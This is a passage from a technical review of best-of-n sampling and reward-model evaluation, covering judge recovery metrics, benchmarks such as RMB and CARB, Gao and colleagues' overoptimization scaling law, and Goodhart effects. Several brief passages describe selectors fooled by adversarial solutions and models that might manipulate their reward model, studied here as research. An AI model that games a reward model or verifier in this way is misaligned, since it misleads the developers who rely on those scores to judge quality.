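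The pool size cancels out, so in this model ρ fully describes the selector for any n. The middle of the pool is as informative as the top because the relationship between score and quality is linear throughout. A separate measure of the top is needed only when that relationship is not linear, as when many of the highest-scoring answers are bad.

Real data often depart from the model. Landesberg also tested GPT-4.1-nano, a cheap judge, against reference grades from GPT-5.2 and found a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but a recovery of only 2%. On 512 math prompts whose answers were either right or wrong, a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 came with 30% recovery. The within-prompt correlation is an average over the whole pool, so it can fail to reflect whether the judge ranks the top answers correctly.

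Recalibrating the scores did not help selection either. Landesberg rescaled each judge's grades to match the reference scores better, without reversing the order of any two grades. The overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points. This follows from the formula in the previous section, because only the order of the scores affects which answer wins. When Landesberg also used each answer's length in the rescaling, recovery rose by 2.6 points, but accuracy on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points. Length broke many of the ties, though not reliably in favor of the better answer.

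### Judging two answers side by side

A judge that gives two answers the same grade may still be able to identify the better one when it compares them directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by having GPT-5 grade each answer separately and then compare the two.

| Method | Pairs tied | Pairs in the right order, ties counting half | Recovery in best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grades | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
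| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate grades tied although the reference scores did not. The direct comparison gave a verdict on 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore often tell apart answers that it had graded equally. Both recovery figures are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, but the gap between the two methods is large.

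The evidence for pools of four is mixed. Landesberg first combined the available comparisons for 3,741 prompts by counting each answer's wins. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, and top-1 accuracy from 31.8% to 40.8%. But almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons that a pool of four requires, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

A stricter test reversed the result. The table shows recovery when the judge graded four answers separately, when it compared all six pairs, and when it compared only four pairs. Landesberg treats four comparisons as using about the same resources as four separate grades.

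| Judge | Prompts | Separate grades | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all the pairs used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and led both judges to make worse choices. Landesberg concludes that comparisons help only when they are accurate enough for the task and the budget. Choosing from a pool of four is harder than choosing from a pool of two because the best answer has to beat three others instead of one.

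However, the samples are too small to settle the matter. For both judges, six comparisons did worse than four, which suggests a good deal of noise, since extra comparisons should normally improve the choice if they are better than guessing. The best-of-2 result is strong evidence that separate grades hide information, but a developer can't assume that pairwise judging will recover it in larger pools.

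### Proxy labels and a small pilot

All the study's results depend on the reference scores, which came with the released data. Landesberg used them as given and warns that they are only stand-ins for true quality. This matters most when comparing judges. If another language model assigned the scores, a judge with similar tendencies could agree with them for reasons unrelated to quality, which might explain part of GPT-5.2's large lead. The paper doesn't describe the scoring in enough detail to tell.

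GPT-5's recovery from separate grades was 21.0% in the main test but 79.8% on the 40 prompts of the stricter test, and Landesberg does not explain the difference. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of nearly 60 points, so the two tests probably differed in something besides the number of prompts. The 21.0% figure may therefore not describe GPT-5 as a judge in general.

The main pools mix answers from two models and two sets of instructions, whereas ordinary best-of-n draws every answer from one model. Landesberg tested the ordinary setup in a small pilot, with four fresh answers from Llama-3.3-70B to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation 0.29, top-1 accuracy 27.4% and recovery 2.2%. This is the sharpest contrast in the paper between overall agreement and useful selection,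 but with only 24 prompts even the sign of the recovery is uncertain.

### Ten reward models trained on flipped labels

Landesberg tested judges on the pool size they would be used with. Developers more often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a standard set of answer pairs and then use it with a larger pool. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy on pairs predicts performance with a larger pool.

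Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on the same preference data. For each model they flipped a different share of the labels, so that the worse answer in those pairs was marked as preferred. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as imperfect selectors, which gives 90 combinations. They measured each selector's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and then ran best-of-n on the same 2,733 prompts with 1,280 answers each. The pools were far larger than Landesberg's, and the experiment required about 35 million reward scores.

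Their measure of success is the same as recovery. It divides the gold-score gain from using the imperfect selector by the gain from using the gold model itself. Its rank correlation with pairwise accuracy was 0.75, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated. For PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the correlation was 0.61.

Accuracy was also useful for choosing the single best selector. Wen and colleagues gave the most accurate selector a score of 1 if it had the best result, 1/2 if the second best, 1/3 if the third best, and so on. The average score for best-of-n was 0.63, compared with about 0.31 for a selector picked at random from nine.

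The correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and results is fairly strong, though Wen and colleagues call it weak. Their more convincing point is that selectors with nearly the same accuracy sometimes had quite different results. In a more realistic check, they used a range of public reward models to pick from 32 answers. Higher accuracy on RewardBench again went with better results, but results again varied among models of similar accuracy.

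The design probably overstates how well accuracy predicts results, because all ten models had the same fault to different degrees. Random label noise makes a model worse on every kind of pair, so a test on any kind can detect it. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted results much less well when they varied the amount of training data than when they varied the size of the model. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data may have been too similar in accuracy.

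If noise were the only problem, accuracy would be all that a developer needed. Suppose again that score and quality are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The chance of ordering a random pair correctly is then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and recovery is ρ, as before. A selector with 60% pairwise accuracy would have 31% recovery, one with 75% would have 71%, and one with 90% would have 95%, whatever the pool size. Wen and colleagues derived a prediction from the same assumptions and found selectors that fell well off the predicted curve. They take this as a sign that errors other than random noise were at work, including some that grow worse as selection becomes more intense.

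#### Which pairs predict the result

Wen and colleagues also tested which kinds of pairs are most informative. They ranked many answers to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted PPO results best on pairs with a better answer from near the top and a worse one from the middle. For best-of-n, it predicted results best when the better answer came from the middle and the worse one from lower down.

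This seems to count against the claim that only the top matters, particularly with 1,280 answers in the pool. Wen and colleagues suggest that best-of-n depends more on middling answers because it changes a model's output less than PPO does. Another explanation, consistent with the previous section, is that they sorted the answers by true quality, while best-of-n selects by score. A poor answer can win only if the selector scores it above the better ones, and a selector that often ranks poor answers above middling ones is making this kind of mistake, as selector B did in the pool of eight. If this is right, low-quality answers belong in a test of best-of-n, as long as the test checks whether any of them are ranked first. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

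#### More answers per prompt

Wen and colleagues propose testing reward models with more answers to each prompt. They compared accuracy on two answers per prompt with several measures that use five answers per prompt. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the best-of-1,280 results.

| Test | Correlation with best-of-n results |
|---|---|
| Two answers, pairwise accuracy | 0.635 |
| Five answers, pairwise accuracy | 0.656 |
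| Five answers, rank of the selector's first choice | 0.650 |
| Five answers, recovery in best-of-5 | 0.666 |
| Five answers, rank correlation over the whole list | 0.664 |

More answers per prompt helped a little and made the results vary less from one sample of answers to the next. With the total number of answers or the annotation budget fixed, adding answers was still generally better for best-of-n than adding prompts. This advantage shrank as the test set grew, and on a small annotation budget it faded quickly as the number of answers per prompt rose. Measures that look only at the top choice did no better than those that use the whole list. With five answers, a test of the top choice reaches only the top fifth of the model's output, while best-of-1,280 returns an answer from roughly the top 0.1% of scores.

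None of these tests matched the 0.75 for accuracy on the original RewardBench answers, which came from a variety of models. The source of the answers may matter as much as their number. The subject of the prompts also mattered. For math prompts, accuracy on math predicted best-of-n results with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other subjects.

### Benchmarks that ask for the best answer

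Some newer benchmarks make the selector pick one answer from several, as best-of-n does. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) allows a direct comparison between this format and pairs, because it builds both pairs and lists from the same graded answers. The answers came from 14 language models responding to 3,197 prompts from real users, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5. Each list has one winner and at least two answers with lower grades. A selector passes only if it ranks the winner above all of them, and the order of the losing answers doesn't matter.

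Selectors scored an average of 17.5% lower on the lists than on the pairs, as expected when one mistake fails a whole list. Selectors with similar scores on pairs could also score very differently on lists. On prompts about harmful requests, the reward model ArmoRM ordered 66.3% of pairs correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro ordered 66.1%, but ArmoRM passed 49.7% of the lists and Gemini passed 29.9%. Safety rules may explain part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues note that general-purpose models sometimes gave a neutral verdict on harmful material.

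Zhou and colleagues then checked RMB against real selection by having various reward models choose the best of five answers to prompts from three outside benchmarks. They compared the models' rankings on this task with their rankings on RMB. The correlations were positive, and generally higher for RMB's lists than for its pairs. Scores on RewardBench correlated poorly with the same results. The researchers chart the correlations for each model and benchmark but give no overall figure, so the size of the lists' advantage is hard to state. Still, this is fairly direct evidence for testing selection itself, because the pairs and the lists share the same prompts and grades.

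Results for reinforcement learning can be even worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the strongest reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with poorer results after training.

RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers, and Malik and colleagues describe the correlation between its scores and best-of-n results as strong. They make a weaker claim for reinforcement learning, where they found that the best reward model also depends on which language model it is used to train.

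With one good answer in four, recovery is accuracy minus 25 points, divided by 75. The leading model in the paper's table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 98.4% of the prompts that test whether an answer stays on topic, a recovery of 98%. On prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, it was right 66.3% of the time, a recovery of 55%. Another highly ranked model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, was right on 37.2% of those prompts, so it recovered only 16% of the possible gain.

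Selection is easier when right and wrong answers differ clearly. When Landesberg applied separate grades to 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, recovery was 86.7%, compared with 21.0% in the main test, which used similar answers from Chatbot Arena. High scores on RewardBench 2 therefore show that a selector can reject wrong answers, but they are weaker evidence that it can choose among several good ones.

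One section of the benchmark covers prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. To do well there, a selector has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between the two groups than among the correct answers. This matters for training, but best-of-n only needs the selector to rank a correct answer first.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves this section out, sets aside 500 of the other 1,763 prompts for development, and tests judges on the remaining 1,263. It shows the judge all four answers at once, in shuffled order, and asks for the best. This prevents the ties that Landesberg found, but it also means the test doesn't measure how often ties would spoil the choice in a system that grades answers one at a time.

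Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extended the one-in-four format to cultural knowledge. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures and ten languages. They produced the good answers by giving strong language models reference material about the right culture, and the bad answers by giving a wider range of models mismatched material. The best selector, a large Qwen3 model, chose the good answer 76.5% of the time.

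To test whether CARB predicts real selection, the researchers had 20 reward models each choose from 16 answers per prompt on three multilingual tests, then compared the models' ranking on these tests with their ranking on CARB. They describe the correlation with CARB as strongly positive for several language models, and the correlation with M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, as weak. As with RMB, they present these correlations as a chart. They give numerical results for reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, where CARB accuracy explained over 60% of the variation in results and M-RewardBench accuracy explained under 10%.

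The four-answer format may not be the only reason for CARB's advantage. M-RewardBench uses pairs, but it also tests general abilities, whereas CARB and the multilingual tests focus on cultural or regional knowledge. Wen and colleagues' result for math prompts suggests that matching the subject can make a large difference by itself. GPT-4o also rated the answers on two of the three multilingual tests and had helped check CARB, so some of the agreement may reflect GPT-4o's own preferences.

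## Pools of up to 60,000 answers: the gap between score and true quality

The tests in the previous section mostly compared selectors at a fixed pool size. Other experiments keep the selector fixed and increase the pool size. In an early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and trained GPT-3 models on it in two ways.

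The first method was to fine-tune a model on worked solutions and take its single answer. The second was best-of-n with a verifier. The researchers fine-tuned a generator briefly, sampled 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a separate model, the verifier, on these labels, about 750,000 in total. For each new problem, the verifier chose one of 100 sampled solutions. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model using a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

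Cobbe and colleagues then varied the number of solutions per problem, again with the 6-billion-parameter models. Accuracy rose until the pool reached 400 solutions, then started to fall. They used 100 by default because it gave most of the benefit with modest computation. They attribute the fall to "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier," which eventually outweighs the gains from a wider search.

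With 400 answers in the pool, the formula for the value of one more answer gives most weight to the calibration curve near the 99.75th percentile. So the verifier's scores probably stopped tracking correctness somewhere in the top percent of solutions, perhaps in the top few tenths of a percent.

The explanation is plausible but inferred from the shape of one curve. Two details of the experiment fit it. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem and then had to rank several hundred or several thousand, so the highest-scoring ones were rarer than almost anything in its training data for a given problem. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse, and they suggest that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse signs of a good solution. A wrong solution with those signs would score very well.

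When several of the top-ranked solutions voted on the final answer, the best number of voters was three to five in a pool of 100 solutions and about 30 in a pool of 3,200. Correct answers must therefore have been common among the top 30 solutions in the larger pool, even though the single highest score had become less reliable.

### Measuring how strongly a pool selects

Pool size is an awkward scale for comparing experiments, because going from 1 to 10 answers changes the result far more than going from 1,000 to 1,010. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how much the probability distribution of the answers that best-of-n returns differs from that of the model's ordinary answers.

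For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ in the second section. Best-of-n is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to return an answer at score quantile u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the winner's average value of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. The formula gives 0.64 nats for a pool of four, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. For large pools, it is almost exactly log n − 1. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains intuitively that best-of-n is roughly like taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give log n, a little more than the exact figure.

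KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, which limits how strongly best-of-n can select. OpenAI's researchers report that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach the same divergence.

The formula assumes that the model almost never produces the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that when answers repeat, the formula gives only an upper limit. Its example is a model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large the pool. For 60,000 answers, the formula would give 10.0 nats.

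The formula provably overstates the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error for a pool of 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore very accurate for long answers and moderate pools, but it can be far off for prompts with short answers.

### The gold and proxy reward models

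Gao and colleagues used this scale in the most detailed study of how true quality changes with pool size. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, generated the answers. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained on human feedback. The researchers used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

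These smaller models, the proxies, ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each one picked the answer it rated highest from pools of increasing size, and the gold model scored its choices. Gold scores are scaled so that the model's ordinary answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

The paper prints the winning answers under a 12-million-parameter proxy for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table summarizes some of them.

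| Pool size | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water through | 0.95 | 0.55 |

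The selected answer's proxy score never falls as the pool grows, but its gold score goes up and down. With 10 answers, the highest proxy score went to the sponge, the usual solution to the riddle, but with 30, another answer scored higher. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole slightly above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second kind of error, the gap between the gold labels and what people want.

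Results from a single prompt are too noisy to show a trend. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose with pool size and, for the proxies in the main comparison, eventually fell.

### The scaling law and its peak

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the average gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Then the gain in gold score over an ordinary answer is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

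where α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. Since d² is the KL divergence, this is the same as αd − β·KL: a gain that grows with d, minus a loss that grows faster.

They settled on this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers and only then ran the experiment with 60,000. They describe the result as a true advance prediction, and it is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had. But the extrapolation is fairly short on the d scale, from 2.43 for a pool of 1,000 to 3.16 for a pool of 60,000.

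The slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), so R peaks there at a height of α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out.

The peak pool size is very sensitive to β because d grows slowly with n. The paper shows its fitted values only in charts, so the numbers in this table are made up for illustration. Both columns use α = 1.

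| Pool size | d | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With β = 0.25, the gain peaks at about 150 answers. Cutting β by a fifth moves the peak to about 1,400 answers but raises the highest gain by only a quarter. For pools of four, the two selectors give almost the same gain. The gain falls slowly after the peak. With β = 0.25, a pool of 60,000 answers, 400 times the best size, still keeps two-thirds of the highest gain, and the gain would not reach zero until about 24 million answers. Drawing somewhat too many answers therefore mostly wastes computation, at least where this formula holds.

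Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to proxy reward models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of data. Both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters, and β fell as the models grew. Larger reward models therefore allowed stronger selection before true quality declined.

The size of the model writing the answers mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter model gave better ordinary answers than the 1.2-billion one, and selection improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL and so at almost the same pool size. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. In these experiments, which compared only two sizes of answering model, the selector was the main limit on useful pool size.

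More training data also helped, though the pattern was less clean. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely changed the error on held-out pairs (0.684 against 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693), while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues also guessed that two proxies with the same error on held-out pairs would do equally well under selection, regardless of their size and the amount of training data. They reported "some weak evidence" for this in pools of 1,000 answers. If they are right, an ordinary test on random pairs is a reasonable guide even for large pools, and the top of the ranking is not the only informative part. But all their proxies had the same design and learned from the same gold model, so they may have differed only in degree, like the ten models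 in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

The formula describes only the gold score. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rises almost linearly with d. They can therefore predict how good the chosen answer will be, but not exactly how much its proxy score will overstate its quality.

### What noise alone predicts

Some exaggeration is unavoidable because picking the highest-scoring answer selects for noise as well as quality, an effect called regressional Goodhart. The size of the exaggeration is easy to calculate when quality and noise both follow bell curves.

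Suppose each answer has a true quality q, and the selector's score is s = q + z, where z is random noise independent of q. Let q and z have the same distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then q and z each account for half of the score on average, so answers that score 4 have an average quality of 2.

When the variances differ, quality accounts for its share of the total variance:

average q given s = s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(z))

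The best straight-line prediction of true quality q from score s has slope Cov(q, s)/Var(s). The score is quality plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to quality, so Cov(q, s) = Var(q) and Var(s) = Var(q) + Var(noise). The slope is therefore Var(q)/(Var(q) + Var(noise)). If quality and noise are both normally distributed, this line gives the exact average quality at each score.

If quality and noise are independent and each has variance 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2. Let m be the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. The winner's score then averages √2·m, with quality and noise each contributing m/√2.

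| Pool size | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Overstatement | Best quality in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 6.05 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 4.28 |

The score overstates the winner's quality by 0.73 standard deviations with four answers and by 2.29 with 1,000. The overstatement keeps growing in larger pools, but the winner's true quality grows just as fast. Recovery is 71% at every pool size, which equals the correlation between score and quality, as in Landesberg's model.

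With a noisier selector, the winner's true quality rises more slowly as the pool grows, but it still rises. If the noise had nine times the variance of quality, the winner's true quality would average 0.33 with four answers and 1.03 with 1,000. The winner's score would be nine-tenths noise, but higher scores would still mean better answers on average, all the way to the top of the calibration curve. A developer can therefore conclude that the pool is too large only if the winner's measured quality falls as the pool grows, not merely because its score pulls far ahead of that quality.

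This model also accounts for the αd term in the scaling law. The average maximum m is close to 1.3 times d for every pool size in the table (1.29 for four answers and 1.35 for 60,000), so noise alone would produce a gain that is almost linear in d, with no β term. Gao and colleagues interpret α similarly, attributing the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart.

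### Why Gao and colleagues blame extreme answers

Gao and colleagues prove the formula for normally distributed quality. It holds exactly when the noise is also normal, and approximately when the noise is confined to a narrow range. If noise of this kind were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. In their experiments it did not, so either the noise has some other distribution or something besides noise affects the scores.

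Scoring errors with a heavy upper tail can lower the quality of the selected answer as the pool grows, even when the errors are unrelated to quality. Gui and colleagues include such errors in their simulations. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) argues that when answers are either right or wrong, the result depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the highest scores.

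Gao and colleagues favored extremal Goodhart in the 2022 version of their paper. A reward model learns how features of an answer relate to quality in its training data, and the relationship may not hold for answers unlike those. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and strong selection will then favor answers that are much too long. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

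Selection from a fixed model can have this problem even though the proxies learned from the same model's answers, because the winners of large pools are very rare answers. The 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 answers, and on average only about three of those would score in the top 1 in 60,000 for their prompt. A proxy that ranks ordinary answers well could have learned almost nothing about answers this rare.

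Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall in gold score and to account for most of the β term. They interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as a sign that larger proxies are more robust.

The experiments measured the rise and fall of the gold score, the accuracy of the formula up to 60,000 answers, and the drop in β with proxy size. They did not check whether the answers chosen from large pools differed from the training data in some feature that the proxy had misjudged, so they do not establish extremal Goodhart as the cause. Heavy-tailed noise could produce a similar curve, and larger proxies might have fewer extreme errors. In the version published at a machine learning conference in 2023, Gao and colleagues leave the attribution to extremal Goodhart out of the main text and conclude only that the noise must violate their assumptions or that other kinds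 of Goodhart are involved.

If the fall comes from unfamiliar answers, labeling the answers that the current proxy scores highly should help, because the next proxy can be trained to correct those errors. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit for reinforcement learning, where the scaling law is slightly different, d(α − β log d). Splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a newly trained proxy each time, would add βd·log k to the final gold score. The loss from ordinary noise, which the α term reflects, would stay the same. They assume that the constants do not change from round to round, and they did not run the experiment.

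Gao and colleagues' taxonomy has two other forms of Goodhart's law. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality without causing it, as length might correlate with being informative. They expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. In adversarial Goodhart, the model writing the answers manipulates the selector. They considered their 2022 models too weak for that and warned that the scaling law may break down for more capable ones.

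### How much training data a large pool needs

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one and test it. Their result is that the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the selector and K is the KL budget, the furthest that selection may move from the model's ordinary answers. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

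The model assumes that every possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a share p of all answers is relevant.

Selection that stays within K nats of the original distribution can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K), where σ is its standard deviation, however good the selector is. Gao and colleagues found the same square-root growth in the rising part of their curve.

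M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is the average. The selector therefore cannot do better than the best of about 2pM answers, which limits its gain to at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed procedure comes close to this limit. It compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses all M comparisons. Covering fewer answers changes log(pM) to roughly log(p√(2M)), which for large M lowers the gain by a factor of at most about √2. The same kind of limit holds when the labels are noisy.

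#### The experiment

The test of the formula followed Gao and colleagues' design with newer and larger models. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The selectors were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Another Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in all.

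They trained ten versions of each selector, using from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each version they recorded the average gain at the pool size that gave the highest gold score. They then fitted four curves, each with two free constants, to these gains. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for the smallest selector.

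| Peak gain grows with | R², clean labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. Over this range √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55 and log M from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two are so nearly linearly related that either curve fits well. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, log M fits slightly better for the smallest selector. With clean labels, √(log M) fits significantly better for the two larger selectors, with R² of 0.989 and 0.972. The abstract reports fits of 97% to 99%, but the noisy-label results go as low as 95%.

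The experiment tests only the part of the formula that involves M. The larger sets of comparisons also covered more prompts, from two at the low end to 1,000 at the high end, so the results cannot separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. In all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed toward low values rather than bell-shaped. The formula still fits, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on the assumption of bell-shaped scores.

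#### From a KL budget to a pool size

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget K in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of what the data could support, and a larger one risks overoptimizing against the selector. They don't translate this into a pool size, but the KL formula makes it possible. For large pools, K is about log n − 1. Setting that equal to log(pM) gives

n ≈ 2.7 × pM

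This inference from their result implies that the pool can grow at most in proportion to the training data. If the budget is instead set by the gain their procedure guarantees, log(p√(2M)), the pool can grow only with the square root of the data. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore support a pool between three and ten times as large.

The inference concerns growth rates and gives no number, because p is unknown. p stands for how much can be learned about answers to some prompts from data about others, and Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized measure. They also fitted the height of the peak rather than the pool size at which it occurred, so their fits don't test the inference directly.

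The formula also differs from Gao and colleagues' when the pool is too large. It stays level once K exceeds log M, whereas they measured a decline. The proof only sets an upper limit on what the best possible selector could achieve. An actual reward model still scores answers that its data doesn't cover, and if some of those scores are much too high, a large enough pool will contain one of those overrated answers.

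Larger pools add little KL divergence, but they take a lot of compute to generate and bring only small gains. On this reasoning, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would support a pool about 22 to 500 times as large, but it would raise √(log M), the term that governs the achievable gain, by only 40%.

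## When high-scoring wrong answers win: two score distributions compared

Suppose a selector wrongly scores one answer in 1,000 above anything else the model could write. Best-of-n then returns one of these answers whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1.6% with 16 answers, 6% with 64 and 63% with 1,000.

Ordinary tests would probably miss this flaw. It affects only 0.2% of answer pairs, so it hardly changes pairwise accuracy. A direct test of best-of-16 on 500 prompts would include about eight pools with a flawed answer, which would lower measured accuracy by at most 1.6 points. That is less than the sampling error, which is about two points on 500 prompts if accuracy is around 70%.

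The bound from Gui and colleagues in the second section implies more generally that any flaw confined to the top share δ of scores has little effect until n is around 1/δ. They conclude that no finite pool can show that quality will keep rising in larger ones. In their simulations, quality fell well before the pool reached 512 answers when they added scoring errors with very heavy tails. With errors whose tails were only slightly heavier than a bell curve's, quality was still rising at 512. Their theory predicts that quality will eventually drop to the level of a random pick in both cases, but much later in the second.

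### The highest right score against the highest wrong score

Some flaws always produce the top score, but more often the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, and the result depends on how high each group's scores reach. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyze problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the best-scoring right answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one. If the model is right 30% of the time, a pool of 100 contains about 30 right answers competing with about 70 wrong ones for the top score.

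Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest values in a sample, can be used to predict the result. With many draws, the highest value depends only on how quickly the upper tail thins out. A classical theorem says that, after shifting and rescaling, the highest value can follow only three types of curve. One is for tails that thin out about exponentially or faster, like a bell curve's, one is for heavy tails, and one is for scores with a fixed ceiling.

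Each group can then be described by the typical level of its highest score and how much that score varies from pool to pool. As the pool grows, accuracy approaches 100% if the right answers' typical highest score exceeds the wrong answers' by an ever larger multiple of this variation. It approaches zero if the wrong answers' lead grows in the same way. If both distributions are bell curves, accuracy approaches a value in between only when they are identical.

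For a bell curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ, the highest of m draws is roughly

μ + σ√(2 log m)

The factor √(2 ln n) is 2.1 for 10 draws, 3.0 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000. The mean adds the same amount to the expected top score at every pool size, but the spread adds more as the pool grows. The group with the wider spread therefore eventually has the higher expected top score, even if its mean is lower.

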